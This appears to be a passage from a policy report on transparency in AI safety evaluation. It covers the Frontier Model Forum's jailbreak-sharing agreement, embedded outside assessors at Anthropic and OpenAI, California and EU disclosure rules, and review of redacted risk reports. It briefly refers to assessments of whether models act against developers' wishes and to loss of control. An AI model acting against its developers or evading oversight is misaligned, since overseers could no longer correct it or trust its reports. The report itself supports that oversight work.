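AI developers can share sensitive findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities of advanced models. A member that discovers a jailbreak affecting other members' models can therefore warn them without publishing it.

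The agreement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, although the same jailbreak may work on their models. Members also compete, so a company may hesitate to share a weakness that reveals how it trains its models. And if a member ignores a warning, its customers can't tell that it received one. A member could reduce this problem by publishing how many warnings it received and how long it took to deal with them.

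### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outside assessors study confidential material and report to the public. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

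Most of these assessments are about whether a model might act against its developer's wishes, not whether people could misuse it. But a company could use the same terms for assessors who examine its misuse tests.

| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, without a company veto | Non-public information |
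| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | A report on released models | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of models from one large training run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
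| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay would be reasonable if an assessor had found a weakness the company needed time to fix, but a company could also use one to hold back findings until after a product launch.

METR now reviews Anthropic's work under better terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, which was a good sign, but readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes. If a company vetoed three damning reviews out of ten, the public would see only the seven acceptable ones, perhaps all without redactions. The new terms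 remove the doubt about whether damning reviews have been vetoed.

Anthropic still has a lot of control over the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and describes the company's right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

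Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be safety, since Anthropic has argued for slower AI development, or ordinary commercial interest. Readers can't tell which mattered more, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

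OpenAI's terms vary more between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press the company to act, but the public might never learn of a problem. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting Transluce publish the results once a model is released.

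Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee said that the company had skipped a safety test, Apollo might be unable to repeat this, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm information relevant to testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the agreement.

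Critics say OpenAI has given much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, so an employee with a complaint might well stay silent.

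OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and has promised to report which further requests OpenAI approved or declined, so outsiders will be able to judge whether OpenAI does deepen the relationships.

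### What California and the European Union require

Assessors' rights come from agreements that a company can decline to renew, so legal duties are more durable. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, as well as reports of serious safety incidents, which are normally due within 15 days.

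The Act lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Under the EU's general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter tell the regulator more than they tell the public. They give the EU's AI Office their safety policies and a report on each model the chapter covers. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

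Both approaches have weaknesses when applied to a misuse forecast. In California, a company decides for itself what it must remove to protect public safety, and nobody outside automatically compares the redacted version with the original. In Europe, an official can read the fuller version, but the public may get only a summary and has to trust the official to notice if it is misleading. Combining the two would work better, with the regulator receiving the full document and the company publishing a redacted version that gives a reason for each omission.

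### Independent review of redactions

A publisher that decides for itself what to withhold can hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. It may do this unintentionally, because the people who know a weakness best are often those responsible for it. An outside reviewer can look for this by reading the full and public versions and asking, for each deletion, whether the passage would help an attacker and whether it would change a reader's conclusions.

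Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why the second question matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

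METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that calling the result roughly two would be more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but sounded more certain than the private one. Publishing the omitted uncertainty would probably not have helped an attacker, and readers learned about the omission only because METR had seen both versions.

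In a 2025 pilot, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 report that included five passages missing from the public version.

An independent reviewer may also be influenced by wanting to be invited back, and it can miss things when the company chooses what to show it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which reduces one source of pressure, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff who take part. A regulator could reduce the pressure further by choosing the reviewer.

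In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to any reliance on experts' private judgement. She argues that people can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements, particularly about loss of control over AI, where measurement methods aren't settled. Other researchers can't improve a method they haven't seen, and reviewers who disagree can't show the public why.

Her argument is strongest for methods and reasoning. A publisher of a misuse forecast can usually explain how many tests it ran, how it chose them and what it counted as success without revealing the attack. The voice-cloning firm could publish all of this and keep its recordings private. If even describing a test would reveal the attack, independent review is much weaker than open checking but better than relying only on the publisher's word.

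### Stating what was withheld

A published list of omissions lets readers judge how much they are being asked to take on trust. The voice-cloning firm's list might look like this:

| Withheld | Reason | Who has checked it | Effect on the conclusion | When the firm will reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, settings and call script | A fraudster could reuse them | Two university researchers | None, since they repeated ten calls with similar results | When banks stop relying on voice checks |
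| Results for each bank | They would point to the easiest targets | The banking regulator | The overall rate hides differences between banks | After the next round of test calls |
| Name of the cloning software's maker | The maker is a client of the firm | Nobody | Readers can't tell whether other software works as well | In six months |

The third row is awkward for the firm to fill in, which is a good reason to require it. A general note that the firm had "removed sensitive details" would not distinguish between withholding a client's name to protect its reputation and withholding a fraudster's script. If the firm has to write down the real reason, it may decide to publish the name or at least show it to the regulator.

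The list of omissions can itself reveal information. Gangs can learn from the second row that some banks are easier to fool than others, though they would have guessed that. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. In December's cryptography case, experts who had promised to stay silent couldn't correct other people's guesses. When even the category is sensitive, a publisher can give the full list to a reviewer and publish only the number of omissions, the reviewer's opinion of them and a date for reconsidering them.
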